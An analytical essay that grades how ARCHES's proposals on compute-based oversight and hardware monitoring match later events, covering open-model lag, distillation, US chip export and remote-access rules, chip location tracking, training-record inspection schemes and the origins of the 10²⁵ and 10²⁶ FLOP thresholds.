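Still, these figures fit Critch and Krueger's expectation well. A lead of four to seven months gives people little time to prepare for dangerous abilities becoming freely available. New York's RAISE Act will have taken about a year and a half from passage to full effect, by which time open models would typically have caught up with everything on the market when legislators voted.

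### Why a short lag does not prove copying

A company behind the leader can catch up quickly without copying anything. If efficiency triples each year, the rate used earlier for compute thresholds, the compute needed for a given ability falls by 31% in four months and by 47% in seven. A company with half the leader's computing power could match the leader's model about seven months later by using the better methods available by then. Researchers publish many of those methods, and staff take others with them when they change jobs.

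Knowing that something is possible also helps developers copy it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that it took more than a year for an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to match GPT-4. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a capable open one only four months later. Rivals could see from OpenAI's announcement that the approach was worth pursuing. DeepSeek's speed is consistent with distillation, but also with a good research team that knew what to look for.

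Compute figures don't settle the question either. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as much. The two models have similar scores and came out less than six months apart. At the threefold yearly rate, better methods would account for a factor of only about 1.7 over that time. Distillation might explain some of the rest, and Moonshot is one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of it. But Moonshot may also have found unusually efficient methods or trained heavily for public benchmarks, and Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure "speculative".

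Distillation may even help to explain why some models remain behind, as The Decoder suggests of Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity. If a closed model refuses to write attacks, a model trained on its answers can't learn much about writing them. The length of the lag is no substitute for developers' access records, which hold the best evidence of unauthorised copying.

### Was the concern justified?

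Claim 7 was that people can turn public systems into dangerous ones, and that developers obfuscate such systems before sharing them. The first part has come true to a limited extent. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the best open models have worrying abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. No publicly known catastrophe has resulted from an altered open model, and none of these models is close to prepotent.

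No leading developer is known to obfuscate its models before releasing them. Critch returned to the idea with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (2023). *TASRA* calls rigorous obfuscation methods "currently too inefficient to be practical" and asks whether cryptographers could find faster ones specifically for neural networks.

Faster obfuscation methods would still not prevent distillation, because an obfuscated model would still produce the outputs that a distiller needs. Closed access comes closer to what Critch and Krueger wanted, since customers can use a model without seeing how it works, but only because the developer doesn't share the model at all. Claim 7 is *partly matched*, because the danger they described is real but developers have either released their weights unprotected or kept them private.

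## Controls on chips and cloud computing

A developer can't recall weights once others have them, but running or retraining a large model still requires powerful chips. That makes hardware the remaining point of control, and Direction 28's third measure was to monitor and often restrict access to it. The closest measures in law are export controls, which the United States introduced mainly to hold back China.

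### Chip controls since 2022

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the chip's performance, its destination and where the buyer has its headquarters. The bureau's measure of performance, "total processing performance" (TPP), multiplies a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value it handles. For Nvidia's H100 this gives

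989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

These published limits had much the same effect as the speed limits in Critch and Krueger's warning. The 2022 rule covered powerful chips only if they could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with that rate cut from 600 to 400. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had slowed in a similar way. The 2023 revision dropped the data-exchange test and set several limits based on TPP, one of them at 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368. Claim 6, that developers gather just below published limits, therefore rises from *not matched* to *partly matched*. The match is partial because the limits applied to each chip, and developers could buy any number of the slower chips.

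The controls have also loosened at times. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would deny licences to export Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments to China at half of what the manufacturer ships to American users and require buyers to keep out unauthorised remote users. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), several large Chinese internet companies have obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Running at 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

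### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company that can't buy chips may be able to rent them from a cloud provider. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. According to Blank Rome's *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, providers would also have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have let the department restrict access for certain people or countries.

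The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the proposal as a way to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services against the United States. It covered foreigners from every country but did not cover American customers. Its coverage of all foreigners makes it closer to ARCHES than a control aimed at China would be. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to two executive orders, one of which, Executive Order 14110, Trump has since rescinded. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists the proposal as not finalised, and there is no sign that the Commerce Department has revived it.

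Chinese companies began renting chips abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. Trade figures thus indicated where large collections of chips were, roughly as Critch and Krueger had hoped supply-chain data would. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

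The United States moved to close this route on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same applies if a company's parent is headquartered in one of these places. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary.

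The trigger is 12 million TPP, counted across data centres that work as one:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips.

At 40% of their peak speed, these chips would need about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about seven months to match the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.5, one of the best open models of early 2026. The threshold is low enough to hinder a developer near the frontier, but a developer willing to wait several months could still train a capable model.

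The rule also applies to whoever holds the chips after export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre that later begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original sale. If a data centre can't or won't give enough information about its customers, the bureau will presume that the exporter knew of a violation. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social networks, are exempt.

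The rule's legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had previously advised that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended the bureau's authority. The bureau now claims that its 2023 rules already restricted some of these arrangements, which lawyers mock in The National Law Review.

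### The control on model weights

The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. It also put the weights of closed models under export control if their training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Executive Order 14110. A companion rule extended the control to weights that foreign developers produced with American chips.

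The control did not cover open-weight models, because American export rules generally don't apply to published information. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a data centre in many countries, but not to post them online for everyone. This distinction makes sense for protecting a trade secret with military value, but much less for preventing unsafe modification.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule as meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those who accept safety and security measures. The rule was closer to Direction 28 than the later rules are, because access would have depended partly on how securely the recipient kept the technology. Most of its duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would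 not enforce them. The control on model weights stayed in the regulations until November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the bureau then removed it and the companion rule, so the United States no longer has an export control specifically for model weights.

### Where a chip is and what it has computed

A licence can't guarantee that a chip stays where the exporter sent it. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reported that some of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips had turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods: inspections, statements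 from the company that has the chips, and location signals from the chips.

For the third method, a server at a known place can send a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

d = 200,000 × t ÷ 2 kilometres.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it, so it can't be in China. A slow reply is less informative, because a busy network also causes delays. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, since anyone who extracts it can answer from somewhere else.

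In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that at the end of November Nvidia announced it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips' location. The announcement largely settles whether tracking is possible, but not whether an owner determined to cheat could evade it.

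Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, so owners who know when inspectors are coming have time to hide evidence. The point is sound, though Rehman is a blogger without legal training. Rehman also objects that the version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

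Location checks don't reveal what a chip is doing or who is using it remotely. For that, researchers have proposed hardware that keeps a record of training. At regular intervals the chip would save a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights, and the developer would keep the data and code. An inspector could then rerun a few intervals and see whether the results match the fingerprints. If the developer has falsified a share f of the intervals and the inspector reruns n of them at random, the chance of catching the fraud is about

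1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the intervals were falsified, 60 random reruns would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In a run with 10,000 equal intervals, the reruns would add 0.6% to the compute. The scheme comes closest to what Direction 28 needs, because it could check any developer's work regardless of nationality. However, it would miss training on chips that don't keep such records, and no government requires chips to keep them. The chips with confidential computing that developers already use can prove which program they are running, which is much more limited evidence.

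The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Measure | Trigger | Main purpose | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Chip performance, destination and buyer's headquarters | Limit China's military and AI capabilities | In force, with case-by-case review for some chips |
| Cloud customer identification | Foreign customers; large training runs by foreigners | Prevent cyberattacks through American clouds | Proposed in 2024, not finalised |
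| AI Diffusion Rule | Advanced chips worldwide; closed weights above 10²⁶ FLOP | Keep advanced AI from malicious actors and give secure users access | Never enforced, formally rescinded |
| Remote-access rule | More than 12 million TPP for companies from China and other listed countries | Stop them from renting what they can't buy | In force since 19 November |
| Chip Security Act | Export of advanced AI chips | Detect smuggling | Before Congress |
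| Hardware records of training | None set | Verify what a developer has trained | Research proposals |

Congress may soon change the list. Its leaders have agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for the last half century. They are also adding the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips more advanced than the H200 for at least 18 months. A third measure, the Match Act, would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

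### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that export controls push rivals to develop their own technology. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 for a law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He sees the same thing happening with AI chips, citing Huawei's shipments in China, which rose from just over 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026.

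If he is right, the controls could undermine Direction 28 in the long run. The United States can attach conditions such as location checks to American chips, but not to chips that Huawei designs and sells in China.

However, China seems to want its own chips even when American ones are available. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology. About 600,000 of the chips, approved by the US but not by Beijing, were waiting in Hong Kong. The satellite comparison is also imperfect, because foreign companies could replace the American parts in a satellite fairly easily, whereas the most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

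This reply doesn't fully answer the critics, because the 2022 controls may be what convinced Beijing that it couldn't rely on American suppliers. Huawei's figures don't settle the question either, since they cover the number of chips but not how powerful the chips are. The controls probably delay Chinese developers now and reduce American influence over them later. For safety, the delay is worth the lost influence only if people use the extra time to make AI systems safer.

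### Rival states and unsafe rebuilding

Direction 28 covers anyone who might rebuild a powerful system unsafely, but export controls depend on where a company is based. A reckless developer in California can own any number of chips and has no federal duty to report a large cluster. Similarly, the H200 conditions limit China to half of American shipments, which helps the United States stay ahead but doesn't affect whether a Chinese company uses its 10,000 chips safely.

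The controls still provide some safety as a side effect, by reducing the number of groups that can train a very powerful system. The November rule also requires data centres to find out who uses their chips, and a future safety rule could rely on the same checks. But distillation lets a developer make up for some of the computing power it lacks. The checks also screen for Chinese ownership, so a dangerous customer from anywhere else would pass them.

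These controls would also miss most people who alter an existing model, because that takes little hardware. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% of their peak speed, they could fine-tune a small part of the model on 100 million tokens in about 11 hours. Sixteen chips are about 2% of the November threshold. They draw roughly 20 kilowatts, as much as three home chargers for electric cars, so supply-chain or power records would be unlikely to reveal them.

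Claim 9, on monitoring and restricting access to hardware, is *partly matched*. Access to advanced chips is restricted, and exporters must check where the chips go. But the restrictions depend on the buyer's country, much of the monitoring is only proposed, and enough hardware to modify a released model is freely available in most of the world. Even MIRI's draft treaty would let someone keep a cluster of sixteen H100s outside a monitored facility.

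## Whether ARCHES influenced the later work

The grades record only how well later events fit what Critch and Krueger proposed. Whether anyone got an idea from ARCHES depends on documents and people, and some evidence would count for much more than other evidence. From strongest to weakest, it could be:

1. an explicit debt, where a lawmaker, engineer or researcher states that an idea came from ARCHES;
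2. a citation of ARCHES for the specific idea, such as oversight that begins at a certain amount of processing power;
3. a citation in passing, for instance in a list of works on existential risk;
4. shared people, such as someone who commented on ARCHES and later helped to write a policy paper;
5. resemblance alone.

An explicit acknowledgment of ARCHES, or a citation of one of its proposals, would connect it to a particular rule. A passing citation would show only that someone knew of the report. Shared people and similar ideas are easy to find in a small field, so they prove little by themselves.

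### Compute as a policy question before June 2020

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published "AI and Compute", which found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. That year, Tim Hwang wrote about how computing power might shape machine learning's effects on society. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) credits Hwang with early work on compute as a governance tool. In April 2020, two months before ARCHES, Miles Brundage and many co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, about ways for developers to make claims that outsiders can verify.

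A technical paper published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in January 2020 mattered at least as much. It set out the scaling laws for language models on which the case for compute thresholds rests. Without them, regulators would have had little reason to expect a model trained with more compute to be more capable.

ARCHES cites none of these four works. Critch and Krueger relied instead on the farm rules and biosafety guidelines for Direction 26, and on papers about obfuscation, intruder detection and demand forecasting for Direction 28. They also compared ARCHES with five research agendas, published between 2014 and 2018, which mostly concern the technical problem of making AI systems do what people want.

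ARCHES seems to have arrived at processing power by asking what in AI development would correspond to a farm's acreage or fuel storage, whereas others arrived at it by measuring training runs. The paper contains the idea of a trigger based on resources, but no unit for the trigger and no evidence on which to base a number.

### The citation search

Three later works are likely places to find the influence of ARCHES, because each deals with how governments could monitor powerful AI. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments continuously track what AI systems can do, where people use them and what goes into building them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, registration and possibly licences for the most capable models. Shavit designed a way for inspectors to check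 what a developer has trained.

The table gives the results of a search in early December 2026.

| Later work | Part searched | ARCHES cited? | Earlier work credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark | Full text and references | No | "AI and Compute"; scaling laws |
| Anderljung and colleagues | All 286 references | No | Brundage and co-authors (2020); scaling laws; Whittlestone and Clark |
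| Shavit | Discussion of related work; 16 of 70 references | No | Hwang |

The search did not cover *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's report on securing model weights, or Heim and Koessler, so any of these could cite ARCHES. The result for Shavit is only partial. The three works it did cover also aren't independent tests, because Whittlestone and Shavit both co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*.

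Even so, the last column shows that these authors acknowledge their sources. Whittlestone and Clark cite "AI and Compute" when they suggest that governments could estimate from published papers how much computation a given ability takes, and they thank both of its authors. If ARCHES had given them the idea of monitoring computing power, one would expect them to cite or acknowledge it.

The lack of a citation to ARCHES is most informative in *Frontier AI Regulation*. When Anderljung and colleagues mention AI that might evade human control, they cite seven works, including Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. ARCHES would have fitted easily into that list, so its absence suggests that they either didn't know it or didn't think of it as a source on the subject. But a missing citation doesn't rule out influence, since people forget where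 they first met an idea, and policy papers tend to cite whatever officials will find persuasive.

### How deep the resemblances go

One of the pilot projects that Whittlestone and Clark suggest looks a lot like Direction 26. Governments would monitor how much of the talent, data and computing power each actor controls, so that they know whom they may need to regulate. The proposal appeared 14 months after ARCHES and, unlike most later laws, is about groups and their resources.

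The resemblance is limited. Whittlestone and Clark said they did not want governments to gain privileged access to companies' internal information. Officials would test products that anyone can buy and analyse published research, whereas the audits in Direction 26 were meant to let outsiders examine systems that a developer would otherwise keep to itself. Whittlestone and Clark also wanted the data for purposes unrelated to catastrophe, such as finding biased face-recognition systems and comparing the strength of national AI industries.

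*Frontier AI Regulation* comes closer to Direction 26 in its purpose. Anderljung and colleagues want regulators to be able to tell before training whether a planned model needs oversight, and they concede that no rigorous method exists for this. They discuss several substitutes:

- a fixed amount of training compute;
- a compute threshold that falls by a formula as benchmark results show that algorithms have improved, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation;
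- an exemption for any model that should be weaker than the most capable model already shown to be safe.

The exemption would cover more models as regulators gained experience, so fewer developers would face the full rules. But the exemption depends on predicting which of two models will be stronger, and a model with less compute may be stronger because of better data or a new algorithm. Critch and Krueger separated necessary from sufficient capacity, but none of these options does, and none starts from experiments that test whether one system dominates another.

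The same appendix raises a problem that belongs to Direction 28. A developer could release a model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold, and somebody else could train it further until the total exceeded the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggest minimal requirements for releasing models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, these would start at 10²⁵ or 10²⁴. Critch and Krueger had also worried about people scaling up public systems, but they proposed obfuscating the code rather than setting conditions for its release.

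ARCHES and *Frontier AI Regulation* both draw on American regulation of other industries, which could explain part of the similarity, though that is a very broad source. ARCHES refers to rules for farms and gene research, while *Frontier AI Regulation* cites those for airports, power plants, drugs, banks and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Both include biosafety rules, but from different programmes.

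Shavit's scheme is closest to the third measure of ARCHES's Direction 28, monitoring hardware. As described earlier, chips save fingerprints of a model's weights and inspectors rerun parts of the training. The scheme also requires governments to track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can secretly stockpile them. ARCHES had only one sentence on supply-chain monitoring.

Shavit's proposal goes much further, and the additional parts have other origins. For example, he calculates how many chips an inspector must examine. The formula has the same form as the one for reruns, with chips in place of training intervals. If a forbidden run used 1% of a developer's chips, and each of those chips kept a record, the inspector would need to check about 230 chips at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. A developer gains almost nothing by using fewer chips for longer, because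 the inspector then has more rounds of inspection in which to detect the run.

He models his scheme on nuclear arms control, in particular the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the international inspectors who check that countries comply with it. For the reruns, he builds on proof-of-learning, a technique in which a developer shows that a given training process produced a given model. He leaves out most of what concerned Critch and Krueger in Direction 28. His scheme doesn't try to stop people from copying finished weights or fine-tuning them on ordinary computers, since controlling that through hardware would mean policing private machines, which he considers unacceptable.

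### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

ARCHES can't be the source of either threshold, because it contains no figure for computing power. At most, it could have given someone the idea of setting a threshold.

*Frontier AI Regulation* is a plausible source for the 10²⁶ threshold. Anderljung and colleagues give the figure as an example of a level above which a general-purpose model might have dangerous abilities. They also suggest exempting everything below it, to give small companies and universities certainty about whether the rules apply to them. They estimate that the compute alone for a model at that level would cost close to $100 million or more.

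The paper's threshold probably predates Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed at the end of October 2023 and which uses the same figure. The paper first appeared in July 2023. Such papers are sometimes revised, so the figure could have been added later, but none of the 286 references is to the order, and the newest ones with a full date are from June 2023. A discussion of possible thresholds written after October would surely have mentioned that the US government had just adopted one.

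Even if the paper came first, the match doesn't show that officials copied it. People who set thresholds like round numbers, and few powers of ten were just above the training compute of the largest models of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a drafter who copied the paper would always have chosen 10²⁶, and one who had never seen it would have chosen 10²⁶ one time in three. The match then only triples the odds of copying, so someone who had thought copying and coincidence equally likely should now put the chance of copying at 75%.

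California's SB 1047 combined 10²⁶ operations with a cost of $100 million, the same pair of numbers as in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The match looks like stronger evidence of borrowing than it is, because the two numbers aren't independent. Anyone who works out the price of such a run gets a similar sum, such as the $140 million estimated for the New York law. The legislators could also have taken the compute figure from the executive order.

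The EU's 10²⁵ threshold dates from the same period. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no compute threshold, and Bertuzzi dated the later figure to 2023. According to Hooker, both numbers reflected the size of the industry's models at the time, which accounts for why they are so close. This doesn't show who proposed the European figure, but it suggests that the figure was chosen to fit the leading models of 2023, whereas Direction 26 reasons from what it would take to overpower humanity.

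### People in common

Citations don't record what people pass on in conversation, and a lot of thinking about AI risk has spread that way. In ARCHES, Critch thanks 18 people for discussions that each included at least three uninterrupted hours. Eight people also gave Critch and Krueger editorial feedback, and Anderljung and colleagues thank two of them, Allan Dafoe and Richard Ngo, in their work on regulation. Ngo, by then at OpenAI, also co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. So did Yoshua Bengio of Mila, the institute where Krueger worked in 2020.

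The acknowledgements of *Frontier AI Regulation* list Gretchen Krueger, who co-authored Brundage's April 2020 paper. She is a different person from David Krueger.

Dafoe and Ngo could have carried the idea of capacity-based oversight from ARCHES into later work. They could equally have brought it to ARCHES, since they commented on a draft, or they might have paid no attention to two directions out of 29. A shared name may be weak evidence of influence, since even co-authors can disagree with their own paper. *Frontier AI Regulation* states that being an author doesn't imply agreement with all of it, and one of its 24 authors, Sara Hooker, a year later became the best-known critic of compute thresholds, one of the paper's best-known suggestions. A person who once commented on ARCHES therefore need not have been persuaded by Direction 26.

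A more promising link is through David Krueger, who wrote *Safety Cases* (2024) with Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli and Thomas Larsen. The paper is about how developers of advanced AI could make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It is now part of the literature on company safety policies, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites it.

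Safety cases complement Direction 26. Critch and Krueger asked which developers should face an audit, and an audited developer could be required to present a safety case. Anthropic has recommended that third parties both decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and judge those arguments, which combines the two ideas.

A year after *Safety Cases*, Clymer was also the first author of the paper discussed earlier with "Threshold Two", the threshold closest to the criteria in Direction 26. By then Clymer had worked with one of the two people who wrote ARCHES. This is the best evidence of influence through people, but it is circumstantial, because the two could have written about safety arguments without discussing a proposal that one of them had published four years before.

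### What readers took from ARCHES

Even people who knew ARCHES may not have known the two proposals. Together they fill three or four pages near the end of the paper. Direction 26 begins on page 96 and Direction 28 on page 100, shortly before the list of further reading. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, left the individual directions out of its summary, so anyone who relied on that summary would not have learned of either proposal.

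Critch and Krueger also wrote ARCHES for AI researchers who already took existential risk seriously, and those readers were unlikely to affect law quickly. In November 2020 Critch proposed that technical researchers influence policy by anticipating what governments would come to demand of AI developers, helping to make those demands legitimate and then providing the techniques to fulfil them. A demand is easier to defend when somebody has shown that companies can meet it.

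This describes fairly well how compute thresholds became practical, but the research in Direction 26 was not what made them so. Developers could comply because they could count the operations used in training, and scaling laws gave regulators a reason to ask for that count by linking it to a model's ability. None of the legal thresholds came from studies of competitive dominance in games, which ARCHES recommended.

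Obfuscation is the one idea with a clear line of descent, and it leads back to Critch himself, in his 2023 paper with Russell.

### Weighing the explanations

ARCHES could have directly influenced a law, a company framework or a security standard, but nothing in the documents supports this. Influence through people is more likely, because there were several routes and such influence leaves few traces. It would probably have been slight, because published papers made the case for compute in much more detail than a drafter would have heard in conversation with someone who had once read a draft of ARCHES.

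Independent development explains more of the record than influence from ARCHES does. The sources that the later authors name are enough to explain their proposals. "AI and Compute" and the scaling laws can account for thresholds in FLOP, and nuclear inspections can account for Shavit's monitoring scheme. Other measures can be explained by their motives. A company that spends $100 million on a model will protect the weights whether or not anyone has written about reimplementation, and the United States restricted chip exports mainly to hold back a rival. Many industries are regulated by size, which probably accounts for much of the remaining similarity to Direction 26.

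Critch and Krueger wrote that people would probably pursue many of the research directions in ARCHES, in some form, for reasons unrelated to existential safety. If so, we should expect later events to match ARCHES well even if nobody involved had read it.

The conclusion is strongest for chip controls and the numerical thresholds, where the other motives and sources are clear. It is weakest for proposals by safety researchers, such as Threshold Two, because these researchers move in the same circles as Critch and Krueger. For those proposals, a sentence of testimony from Clymer or Krueger would be better evidence than any further comparison of texts. For the executive order and the EU's chapter on general-purpose models, a drafting record or an account by one of the officials who chose the threshold could change the conclusion.
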